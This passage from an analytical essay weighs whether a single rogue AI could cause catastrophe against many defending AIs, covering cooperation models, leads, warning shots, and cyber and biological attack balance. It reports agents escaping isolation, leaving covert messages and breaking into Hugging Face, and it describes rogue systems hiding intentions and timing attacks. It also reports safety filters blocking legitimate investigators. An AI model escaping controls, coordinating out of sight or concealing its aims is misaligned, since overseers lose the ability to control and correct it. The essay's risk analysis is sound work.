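In the example, the best two defenders reach 11 ÷ 2ᶜ, the best three 15 ÷ 3ᶜ, and all four 18 ÷ 4ᶜ. The four together beat the rogue system's 10 only if c is below about 0.42. Without the weakest defender, c would have to be below about 0.37, so even a defender less than a third as capable as the rogue system can decide the outcome.

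The other parameter, a, is the asymmetry between capturing and escaping. It multiplies the defenders' joint strength, and a value below 1 means that escaping is easier. At c = 0.3, the four defenders have a joint strength of 11.9, which is enough to capture the rogue system when a is 1. If a is 0.8, which is equivalent to an offence-defence ratio of 1.25, their strength falls to 9.5 and the rogue system escapes.

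When all M defenders are equally capable, the rogue system must be more than a × M¹⁻ᶜ times as capable as each of them. The table gives this threshold for three sets of assumptions.

| | 4 defenders | 9 defenders | 199 defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect cooperation, no asymmetry (c = 0, a = 1) | 4 | 9 | 199 |
| c = 0.3, a = 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 33 |
| c = 0.5, a = 0.37 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.2 |

The last row uses the middle values of the essay's guesses. The essay puts a below 1 in most cases because a rogue system can presumably hide its intentions until the best moment to act. With four defenders, that row gives 0.7, so a rogue system could get away even if it was weaker than each of the four. With nine, it would need a lead of just over 10%. Against nine defenders, a rogue system could therefore need a lead of anywhere from about 10% to ninefold, depending on two guessed numbers.

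### What happens as systems drift apart

The essay's simulations vary all of these guesses at once, along with the systems' capabilities. They assume that improvements come at random times and that each one multiplies a system's capability, so lucky systems pull further and further ahead. Before the systems had drifted far apart, the chance of catastrophe with ten systems was at most 15%, with 95% confidence. With 200 systems it was at most 1%. In a later scenario with more drift, chances above 10% remained quite likely even with 200 systems.

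The figure for ten systems is less reassuring than it looks, because the risk from a single system with no defenders would also stay below 15% with 95% confidence. The essay's range for the chance that a system goes rogue averages 5% but extends well above that. The nine defenders make no visible difference at the 15% bound, although they may lower the average risk.

Drift matters because the joint strength of many weak defenders grows slowly. In the early scenario, about one system in six is at least 2.7 times as capable as the median. In the later scenario, if the spread grows as the essay describes, about one in six is at least 24 times as capable. A summary that accompanied *"Redundant" AI alignment* on the forum LessWrong therefore concludes that having AI systems watch each other would probably help at first and then help less.

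It adds that redundancy could backfire. If only the best defender counts, the danger depends on whether the most capable system goes rogue, and a larger field will tend to have a more capable system at the top. Adding systems would then increase the danger if more capable systems are more likely to go rogue. A reader of the post suggested that they would be, because a stronger AI searches through more possible actions and is more likely to find ones that manipulate its supervisor.

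The simulations leave out alliances between rogue systems, and they draw each system's capability independently. Independent draws probably overstate the drift, since developers hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and copy what works. They may also overstate how varied the field is, because a breakthrough that reached every leading developer at once would move them ahead of the rest as a group.

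### Leads measured in weeks

Leads among released models have been small so far. The median leader on Epoch AI's index was about seven weeks ahead, and the lead over the best open-weight models is about four months. In September 2026, Meta's best model was about 10% behind the two leaders on Artificial Analysis's index. Index points don't measure strength in a fight, but if a 10% lead on the index were a 10% lead in capability, it would be roughly enough against nine defenders in the bottom row of the table and nowhere near enough in the other rows.

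Another approach is to leave strength aside and compare times. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a leading AI that wants to disable its nearest rival. Let A be the time that the leader needs to prepare an attack, D the time that the rival needs to prepare a defence, and L the time by which the rival lags behind. The leader succeeds if

A < L + D

If the rival is seven weeks behind and needs two weeks to build a defence, the leader has nine weeks to prepare its attack. If the attack takes three months to prepare, the rival's defence will be ready first. If defence takes longer to prepare than attack, the attacker wins even without a lead, provided it strikes as soon as it can.

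In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrations, attack and defence each take days and the lag is months, which gives the leader at least a 92% chance of ending up as the only dominant system. In another, the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and the leader's chance falls to 0.3%. They think it fairly likely that lags will exceed attack times, but public figures cover only past lags, and nobody knows how long an attack by a future system would take.

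In the model, several rivals make an attack harder because the leader has to beat all of them in time and divide its resources among them. Uncertainty also protects rivals, because a system that doesn't know whether it is ahead risks being disabled while it prepares an attack, and so has more reason to build a defence first. Companies do not publish everything about the models they run internally, which may leave a rogue system unsure of its position. The same secrecy would keep defenders from noticing a dangerous lead.

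The comparison of times is only about disabling rivals, which a rogue system that released a virus would not need to do.

### How a short lead could become a decisive one

If AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, each generation could help build the next one faster. Researchers call a runaway version of this an intelligence explosion, and it would change how much of an advantage a seven-week lead gives.

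If the leader and its rivals all double their capability once a year, a seven-week lead makes the leader about 10% more capable. If they double every month, the same lead makes it three times as capable, and if they double every week, 128 times. In the table's middle row, a rogue system facing four equal defenders needs to be 2.1 times as capable as each of them. A seven-week lead, no longer than today's, would be enough once capability doubled every six and a half weeks or faster.

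According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

A lead may also grow if more capable systems improve faster. Suppose two systems start at capabilities of 1.1 and 1, and each one's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability. When the leader reaches 10, its rival is at 5.2. When the leader reaches 100, the rival is at only 9.9, so a 10% lead has become a tenfold one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) mentions this kind of compounding as one reason the United States might get powerful AI well before other countries. According to the paper, foreign governments might fear that the leader would use its advantage to threaten their survival.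 They could respond by stealing or sabotaging the leader's model, which would make the lead harder to keep.

The result depends on the assumption about growth. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, the leader slows down first and the rival catches up. Rivals can also catch up by copying the leader. A RAND report on early leads in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do) describes two views. In one, rivals invest and copy, so an early lead erodes, and the only real uncertainty is how fast. In the other, this technology may differ from earlier ones in ways that let a leader stay ahead permanently.

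Being ahead might also matter less than advocates of racing suppose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes AI progress as a ladder of capability levels, on which a system at level 30 might have a decisive advantage over opponents at level 15 but not over opponents at level 29. Military strength may depend mostly on how many weapons, such as drones, a country has, in which case slightly better software would not overcome a much larger stock. On this view, a decisive advantage requires a sudden lead large enough to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, and such leads are hard to get.

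The record up to late 2026 favours the sceptics. If AI help with research already made leads compound, the top developer should be staying ahead for longer and by a wider margin, but every lead since GPT-4's has been much shorter. That could still change within a few months if growth sped up. Also, if a company used its best system internally to speed up its own research, outsiders would not see its lead until it released something.

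Acceleration might also help an attacker by reducing the lead it needs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, threats and countermeasures could both speed up and keep pace with each other. In other fields, countermeasures depend more on physical work, which AI is less able to accelerate. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, A would shrink while D stayed much the same, so a rogue system could manage with a smaller lead. The 2026 paper still names cyberspace as a place where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Its two claims about cyberspace are compatible if countermeasures keep pace only for defenders whose AI is about as good as the attacker's.

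The same paper warns that automating AI research could weaken human oversight, and that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. A developer that let its AI do the research with little checking might move fastest, and a hidden flaw in that AI could pass to its successors. The leading system would then be more likely than average to be misaligned. The essay on redundancy suggested that the same may be true of capable systems generally.

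### Arriving after the others

A rogue system's prospects also depend on when it appears, because other AI systems may already be using the computers it would need. Shulman (2022) argues in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'* that there is now plenty of room for explosive growth, because the solar system could support trillions of AI systems and robots for every living human. In the far future, once aligned systems had filled that room, a new rogue system would be vastly outnumbered and have no special advantages in a world full of AI police.

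The simulations point the other way, with defenders doing well at first and worse over time. This is because a system there becomes more capable by improving itself, regardless of what the others own, so the gaps between systems widen, whereas Shulman's newcomer needs resources that others hold and guard. His argument seems stronger for a stray copy, which would have to obtain every machine it ran on. A misaligned successor to a popular model would be in a much better position, since its developer would give it data centres and customers on the day of its release.

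His conclusion also requires defenders to be very reliable. If there were one serious attempt a year and aligned systems stopped 99.9% of them, the chance that at least one got through in a century would be about 10%. With one attempt a month, it would be about 70%. The most dangerous time may be when some systems can already cause a catastrophe but aligned ones have not yet spread into the places that need protecting.

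### Weak systems that attack too early

Failed attacks might provide warnings during that period. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) argues that the first rogue AI to attack will probably be one that has badly overestimated its chances. The title refers to a video-game player who charged in before his team was ready and got everyone killed. It is extremely hard for a scheming AI to judge when it is strong enough, and it cannot wait forever, because its owners might replace it or a rival might move first. On this argument, the most overconfident system attacks first, fails, and alerts everybody.

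To illustrate this, titotal simulated a thousand rogue systems that each needed ten years to prepare an attack with an 80% chance of success. Their estimates of that time were right on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack usually came after about 3.8 years, long before the systems were ready. In a second simulation, developers released new models over five years, and the later ones needed less time and estimated it more accurately. Half of the first attacks still came within 1.7 years, and the median first attack was 7.6 years premature. Titotal stresses that all of the numbers are invented.

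The argument works only if there are many rogue systems. In the first simulation, each system is as likely to guess too high as too low, and the first attack comes too early if any system guesses too low. The chance that none does is about 0.1% with ten rogue systems, 12.5% with three and 50% with one. Copies of one model wouldn't help the argument much, since they would tend to make the same misjudgement.

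A premature attack has some chance of success and might do great damage even if it failed. It could prompt other rogue systems to attack, since they would expect a crackdown. titotal also accepts that an extremely fast intelligence explosion would defeat the argument, because an AI could go from harmless to unstoppable before anyone saw a failed attempt. An AI that attacks only when it is nearly certain of winning also gives no warning, and developers' safety tests may select for such systems by removing the clumsy ones.

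Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any warning would come from a much weaker AI. In "Will there be warning shots?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a system able to kill everyone would not make a mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. They advise people to act on the warnings that already exist. titotal is more hopeful about how people would react, citing the decades of airport security after the September 2001 attacks and the damage Chernobyl did to nuclear power.

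*Preparing for a warning shot* takes a middle position. The assumption that AI would go straight from seeming fine to taking over now looks weaker, partly because AI systems' abilities have turned out to be so uneven. But almost no one is planning what to do after a warning, especially an ambiguous one, and real incidents tend to be ambiguous. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some people saw a warning about rogue AI, while LeCun blamed the engineers for failing to isolate the agents.

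### What measurements could settle

Experiments could replace some of the guesses in the table. To estimate a, researchers could have copies of the same AI model attack and defend a simulated network, starting with equal computing budgets. If the defender needed 1.25 times the attacker's budget to hold out, a would be 0.8. To estimate c, they could add defending copies and see how much stronger an attacker the group could stop. If going from four defenders to eight let them hold off an attacker with 1.6 times the budget, c would be about 0.32. Tests with models from different developers would be more informative, because a real defence would have to combine systems that rival companies own. The results might not carry over from computer networks to biology.

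Test scores are weak evidence of lags in dangerous abilities. Developers could record the date an internal model first passed a given test, such as taking over a defended network, and an outside body could compare the dates across companies. Those records would show whether the leader's advantage was growing before the public saw it. If companies also reported how much faster their research went with AI than without it on the same projects, the records would help show whether AI was accelerating development.

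Early warnings are harder to measure because undetected attempts go uncounted. Developers could estimate what they miss by staging misbehaviour in their own systems and counting how much of it their monitors catch. If monitors caught most misbehaviour by weak models but much less by strong ones, a series of clumsy failed attempts would be poor evidence that the strongest systems were behaving.

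## Whether attack is easier than defence

If attacking is much easier than defending, a rogue system (in this section, a model with all its copies) could succeed with a small lead or none. Barak accepts that AI may help attackers more than defenders, but he thinks defenders with far greater resources can still resist them. Several readers disputed this in the comments on his post.

### A finite ratio and a short deadline

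Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, writes in the comments on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that he expects superintelligent AI to bring about a hundred years of technological progress in five, including many very lethal technologies. He expects aligned AIs to fail to defend the world against at least one of them. He argues that to be confident of surviving, a person has to believe that a defence against each of these technologies is possible and can be prepared in time. Humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far, but with a few very close calls, and Scher doubts it would survive several more such technologies within a few years.

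Small risks add up across dangerous technologies, as they do across many AI systems. If defenders had a 97% chance of coping with each of 20 dangerous technologies, and the chances were independent, they would cope with all 20 only 54% of the time. But the chances are probably not independent, because the same advantages in computing power, money and organisation would help against most of the technologies. Some of Scher's examples, such as nanobots, may also turn out to be impossible, in which case they add nothing to the risk.

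Barak replied that Scher seemed to assume an infinite offence-defence ratio, and that he saw no reason for this assumption. If the ratio is finite, defenders with a large enough advantage in resources will offset it. Scher answered that he also expected it to be finite for the vast majority of dangerous technologies, but that defenders may still be unable to meet a finite requirement. For example, nobody could have stopped an asteroid heading for Earth 200 years ago. Deflecting one takes a limited amount of knowledge and industry, but more than people in 1825 could have built up in a few years.

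Greenblatt argued that the number of defenders needed per attacker could be very high for some engineered organisms. His example was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Barak thought that 5,000 biologists preparing defences would have a good chance against 50 who were trying to do as much damage as possible. Greenblatt replied that if 50 experts could build mirror bacteria, it would plausibly take more than 5,000 to keep deaths below 30%, partly because the bacteria might also kill most large plants, so the ratio could be well over 100. Another commenter expected mirror bacteria to be too hard to make and, in the end, possible to counter. Barak said that he was not a biologist and was not at all sure that intelligence was the limiting factor for either side.

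Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that people could win a war against a rogue AI, depending on which AI systems they could use. He guesses that defence is not much harder than attack once technology is fully developed, though defence might then require everybody to live in sealed laboratories. He also thinks US intelligence agencies could probably stop a mirror-bacteria project if they tried. He worries mostly about an intermediate period, when attackers can already build things like mirror bacteria and defenders are not ready.

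Barak therefore has to show that, for every weapon a rogue system could build, the ratio is not just finite but smaller than the defenders' actual advantage, and that they have time to use that advantage. Otherwise he has to rely on the police stopping the system first. His critics need only one weapon, but it has to be physically possible, within reach of a system with a small share of the world's resources, and too fast or too costly to counter.

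### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between attack and defence changes with the amount that both sides spend. A wall along a whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because attackers can go round the shorter wall. In 1940 the German army went round the Maginot Line, a chain of French forts that did not cover the border with Belgium.

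Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has N flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw can use it unless the defenders have found and fixed it. If the attacker finds A flaws at random and the defenders find D, the number that only the attacker knows about is, on average,

A × (N − D) ÷ N

If there are 100 flaws to find and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker ends up with 9 usable flaws when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, and 9 again when each finds 90. More effort by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defenders later.

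The formula also gives the offence-defence ratio. The table shows how much effort an attacker needs to find an average of one usable flaw, where one unit of effort finds one flaw.

| Flaws found by defenders, out of 100 | Attacker's effort for one usable flaw | Defenders' effort per unit of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 50 | 2 | 25 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 100 | 1 |

The ratio of the defenders' resources to the attacker's is highest when the defenders have found half the flaws. It then equals a quarter of the total number of flaws, which is 2,500 to 1 for a program with 10,000. Barak is right that the ratio is finite, but defenders with 99 times the attacker's resources would still leave the attacker a usable flaw unless they found about 99% of the flaws. One flaw is seldom enough for a catastrophe, though, and an attack that needed several at once would be harder.

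The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this favours the defenders. AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, so a defending system would probably find many of the flaws that a rogue one found. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which is unrealistic for software that changes every week.

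Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern, first favouring attack and then defence, wherever defenders can eventually cover every point of attack and full coverage of a point stops attacks there. They doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor hits half the time and the defenders fire one at each missile, on average 5 missiles out of 10 get through, and 50 out of 100, so more spending on both sides makes things worse for the defenders. Swarms of defending drones might cover every approach, because drones can hover in place and deal with several attackers in turn.

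AI can raise spending on both sides very quickly, since a developer can copy software at little cost. But defenders benefit only if they spend the money, a point that *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes about organisations that lag behind in security. If a company invests nothing in defence, an attacker who invests a little has the advantage, however good the defences the company could have bought.

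### A world that one person could destroy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Building a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from ordinary materials. He argues that secrecy would eventually have failed, because other scientists would have made the same discovery, and that many cities would have been destroyed even under the harshest policing.

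Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or at least a halving of the world's economic output for more than a decade, so it includes disasters well short of a permanent loss of control. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

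If Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, a rogue AI system would join the small group willing to use a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The AI would probably be more competent than the rest of the group. Aligning most other AI systems would then not reduce the danger much, unless they monitored everybody. Boaz Barak rejects the hypothesis, partly because of how governments acted during the Covid-19 pandemic.

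The physicist and technology writer Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the danger of superintelligent AI lies in the power it would make available, and that it matters much less whether a human or the AI uses that power. Deep knowledge of nature has always had both beneficial and destructive uses. Quantum mechanics made much of modern medicine and electronics possible, and also nuclear weapons. An AI good enough at science to find new cures could also find what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap weapon that could kill most people.

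He thinks alignment would be an unstable protection because somebody will always want an AI without the restrictions. Armies and some open-source developers will draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places, and users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards at little cost. He also thinks much alignment research has increased the risk. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards the answers people prefer, made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and ChatGPT's success helped start the race towards superintelligence. In a postscript he compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. A swimmer probably needs strong arms to reach the Olympics but will get worse by training nothing else.

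If Nielsen is right, the argument that one misaligned system is enough for catastrophe is too narrow, because one obedient system with a murderous user would also be enough. But he offers no proof that a recipe for ruin exists, and he compares the present state of the subject to early climate science, when experts disagreed because they trusted different simple models. He also concedes that using AI to deal with problems as they arise will work well in the short term. His claim that control is not the fundamental issue is less convincing for a rogue system that needed no new weapon. AI systems that already ran most robots, power stations and supply chains could harm people with ordinary equipment, so it would matter very much who controlled them.

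### Software

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions the usefulness of a single verdict on whether attack or defence has the advantage. The "offence-defence balance" can refer to the extent of the damage, the difficulty of an attack or the temptation to strike first, and people would want to move it towards defence whatever the verdict. For the question of whether one rogue system is enough for catastrophe, the extent of the damage and whether people could recover from it matter most.

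AISI has measured how well AI models attack a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and was the first to beat both networks AISI was then using. Since then, GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over a hardened network in every run.

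These results measure attack without defence. The 32-step network had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. Misconfigured tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 showed that models can also break into live systems, but there were too few incidents to tell how often such attacks would fail.

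Defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, about three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43 of them. Repairs took about 45 minutes on average.

Getting repairs to users takes much longer. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix became available to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that 8% remained open after a year. Attackers typically began to exploit such flaws on a large scale within five days. In 2017 the WannaCry malware spread to more than 200,000 computers, some of them in British hospitals, two months after Microsoft had released a fix. Barak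 makes a similar point in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* about MD5, a method for checking that data is genuine. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996, and many systems still used it in 2020.

These delays give a rogue system time to steal money, rent computers and copy itself, so software matters a great deal in the scenario where a small system hides and grows. But a cyberattack would rarely be a catastrophe by itself. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating the switches by hand. People can rebuild computers from backups, and a flaw stops being useful once everyone has installed the fix. To cause a catastrophe, a rogue system would probably need its hacking to lead to something more lasting.

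### Biology

A rogue AI could cause lasting harm by engineering a pandemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology already favours the attacker and that AI may increase this advantage. Better models may not restore the balance. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable AI for predicting protein structures might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a somewhat weaker model. In that case, a defending system's lead over the rogue one would offer little protection.

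Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later research, but their conditions suggest why these attacks are hard to defend against. Defenders would have to prepare for every pathogen that somebody might release, and they can't make a vaccine for each one in advance. Some protections work against almost any pathogen, such as clean indoor air, good masks, and checks on who can buy dangerous materials. If these were in place everywhere, attackers might have no gaps left to exploit.

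A rogue system would also need someone to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Four of those with AI help (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the others (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could not have detected a modest effect on the completion rate. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could have been due to chance.

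This is some evidence that hands-on skill was a real obstacle, which favours the defenders. But it is a weak guide to what a rogue system could do in late 2026, because the models dated from mid-2025 and the participants were beginners. A capable system could try to hire experienced technicians and hide the purpose of the work from them, or use automated laboratories. No published trial has tested current models in this way.

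Countermeasures such as vaccines are slow to reach people. In January 2020 the company Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome. The public received the first doses of a fully tested vaccine, made by a rival, that December. At the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any dose. The international 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. In that time, an unchecked disease that doubled every five days would grow from a hundred cases to about a hundred million. Masks, isolation and travel bans would slow it, as they slowed Covid-19.

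People can also prevent an attack by not developing the means for one. Nielsen recounts that many scientists working towards mirror life publicly abandoned it after concluding that it was too dangerous. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine to make it. Such measures would stop a rogue system only if every supplier applied them, but even partial adoption would leave it with fewer places to get what it needed.

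### Physical force and infrastructure

To defeat people by force, a rogue system would have to control weapons, the soldiers or robots that use them, and the factories, fuel and electricity that supply them. It would then have to hold all of this while armies tried to take it back. Defenders already have nearly all the weapons and factories, and an attacker in a ground war traditionally needs about three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through. In this domain, a system with 1% of the world's resources is in roughly the position of North Korea in Barak's analogy.

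A rogue AI system could take over existing weapons, which would reduce the resources it needed. Most weapons still need people to load, fuel or fire them, though people have sometimes given machines a role in the most serious decisions. Nielsen mentions the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. A rogue system might also deceive a government into starting a war, without needing any weapons of its own.

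Attacks on infrastructure are easier, because disabling one well-chosen target can affect many people. Electricity grids depend on large transformers that can take more than a year to replace, so an attack that physically destroyed many of them would be far worse than the one in Ukraine. Millions might die if a whole country lost power for months. Such blackouts would have to hit many countries at once to threaten humanity as a whole, and they would also cut off the electricity the rogue system needed to run.

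This may change as armies buy autonomous weapons and companies buy robots. If a software update could turn a million armed drones against their owners, the attacker would not need to build anything, and whether attack is easier than defence in physical conflict would depend on whether it is easier in software.

### Delays that computing power cannot shorten

Barak's argument relies on defenders having far more computing power, but this speeds up only part of a response. If defenders have k times as much and it shortens the thinking in proportion, the time to respond is

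thinking time ÷ k + time for everything else

Designing the Covid-19 vaccine took about two days, and everything else took about eleven months. A hundred times more computing power would have saved less than two days of design time. AI might also shorten trials by predicting which vaccines would fail, but companies would still have to make the doses, and nurses would still have to give them. Software has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a patch takes 45 minutes to write and 55 days to install on half of the affected machines, the flaw would remain open almost as long even if writing the patch took no time.

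The faster progress that Scher forecasts would make this worse. If AI sped up research twentyfold, a defender's two-year lead over an attacker in discovering a dangerous technology would shrink to about five weeks. The time needed to build a vaccine factory or replace a country's power transformers would shrink much less, at least until robots did most of that work.

Defence is slower partly because it needs human consent. Companies postpone updates that might interrupt their work, some people refuse vaccines, and governments debate before they close borders. A rogue AI system would not wait for permission, and defending systems could move faster if they also ignored objections, but humans would then have less control over them. Governments can obtain some of this consent before an attack by agreeing on emergency powers and running drills.

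Attackers face delays too. To get an army of robots, a rogue system would have to build or steal them, and the defenders would be building more of their own in the meantime. But a pathogen multiplies by itself, so the attacker would need to make only a small amount, while the defenders would have to protect billions of people.

### Where one system is most likely to be enough

Most of the case that one misaligned system could be enough therefore rests on biological attacks. The evidence for software attacks is much better, but people can usually repair the damage. An attack by physical force would take more resources than a single system is likely to have, unless it was already far ahead of its rivals. A pandemic could start with few resources, continue after defenders had shut down the system that released the pathogen, and spread faster than people could make countermeasures, which take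 months. But nobody has shown that a pathogen could kill enough people to count as a catastrophe, or that an AI system could produce one without being caught.

New evidence could weaken this case. Trials might show that current models still give experienced technicians little help. Health agencies might show in drills that they can go from identifying a new disease to mass vaccination within 100 days. Audits might show that suppliers refuse dangerous orders. If trials of air filtering in schools and offices sharply cut the spread of ordinary respiratory diseases, and governments then installed it widely, an unknown pathogen would also spread more slowly. Opposite results would strengthen the case, especially if current models could guide a whole project.

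Cyberattacks would become the greater worry if attacking models kept breaking into networks defended by models with far more computing power, and if they could use that access to do lasting physical damage. AISI could test the first condition by adding active defenders to its tests and varying each side's computing power. For physical force, the main thing to track is how many autonomous weapons and robots an intruder could command through a single network.

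## Whether other AI systems would act against a rogue one

The defenders' resources help only if people have defending systems running, with permission to act, when a rogue system attacks. Those systems must also be willing to oppose it, even if it is a copy of one of them or offers them help. Events in 2026 gave some evidence on both points. In this section, "agent" means one copy working on one task, and "system" means a model with all its copies.

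### The deployment problem

A careful developer faces what Karnofsky calls the "deployment problem". If it releases an extremely powerful system too early, the system may be misaligned and cause a catastrophe. If it holds back, a less careful rival may release a dangerous system, and nobody will have a safe one strong enough to oppose it. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can kill all the racers.

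He wants careful developers to align their own systems, demonstrate dangers to others, agree with rivals to slow down, guard their model weights against theft, and help governments look for reckless projects. He also wants them to deploy safe systems quickly to protect everyone else. Aligned systems could find and fix security holes before a rogue system used them, and could compete with it for money and allies. Rival companies could also let each other's AIs inspect their work, provided the AIs reported only signs of danger.

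For safe AI systems to stop a rogue one, they and the people behind them must together be at least as powerful as the unsafe systems, and must remain so as both improve. Karnofsky thinks people should be optimistic by default if misaligned systems are rare, partly because a system that expects to lose has less reason to attack. He concedes that a heavily outnumbered system might still cause a catastrophe. He also warns that a developer can easily persuade itself that its own systems are safer than everyone else's.

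Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the developer keeps its best model switched off, and a 4% chance if the developer uses that model for defence. Using the model lowers the total risk as long as its own chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 6%. Systems may share flaws, so finding one misaligned system raises the chance that the defending model is dangerous too, perhaps above 6%.

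### What OpenAI switched off

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident in detail.

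OpenAI restricted its own models several times around the time of the incident. The table combines details from Wijk and colleagues, Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

| When, in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
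| Between 5 and 7 July, before the break-in | A number of evaluations, while it closed a security hole that agents had used |
| Immediately after the break-in | Work by its most advanced models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet |
| After the break-in | All use of the internal research model, which it deactivated and encrypted |
| Announced in August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release, for two weeks |
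| Still in force on 26 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run |

The pause in early July did not prevent the break-in. OpenAI replaced the server that agents had been using to leave each other messages, erasing those messages, and restarted its experiments on 7 July. The new server blocked one way to communicate, but new agents were still inclined to look for others, and by the next afternoon they had found one.

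The later pauses weakened the defence, though less than a complete shutdown would have. Pausing training delays the next model but leaves the existing ones running. GPT-5.6 Sol remained available to the public, and the three investigators used it for most of their analysis. The restriction on tools hampers defence more, because a model that can't run code can read the records of an attack but can't repair a machine. The internal research model was no longer available to anyone, including OpenAI's researchers.

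This was a far narrower response than in Krueger's exercise, where the players unplugged every server. But OpenAI owned the systems that had gone wrong and could turn them off. If a rogue copy had been running on computers that OpenAI did not control, the same restrictions would have limited the company's own models but not the rogue one. Campus Technology reports that OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be capable enough at hacking to cause severe harm. Hacking ability is therefore a reason to restrict a model, even though it would also make the model a strong defender.

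### Defenders locked out by safeguards

A defending system may also be running but refuse to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

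Wijk and colleagues had the same problem at OpenAI's offices. Filters meant to prevent hacking interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version of Sol without them, which they call crucial to their work. They could ask OpenAI in person, but a company under attack at the weekend might not get an answer in time.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. This is sensible, but it means relying on open-weight models, which lag behind the best closed ones and are just as available to attackers. Developers of closed models could reduce this disadvantage by verifying hospitals, power companies and security teams in advance and giving them access with fewer filters, though a rogue system could steal those accounts.

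### How much authority defenders need

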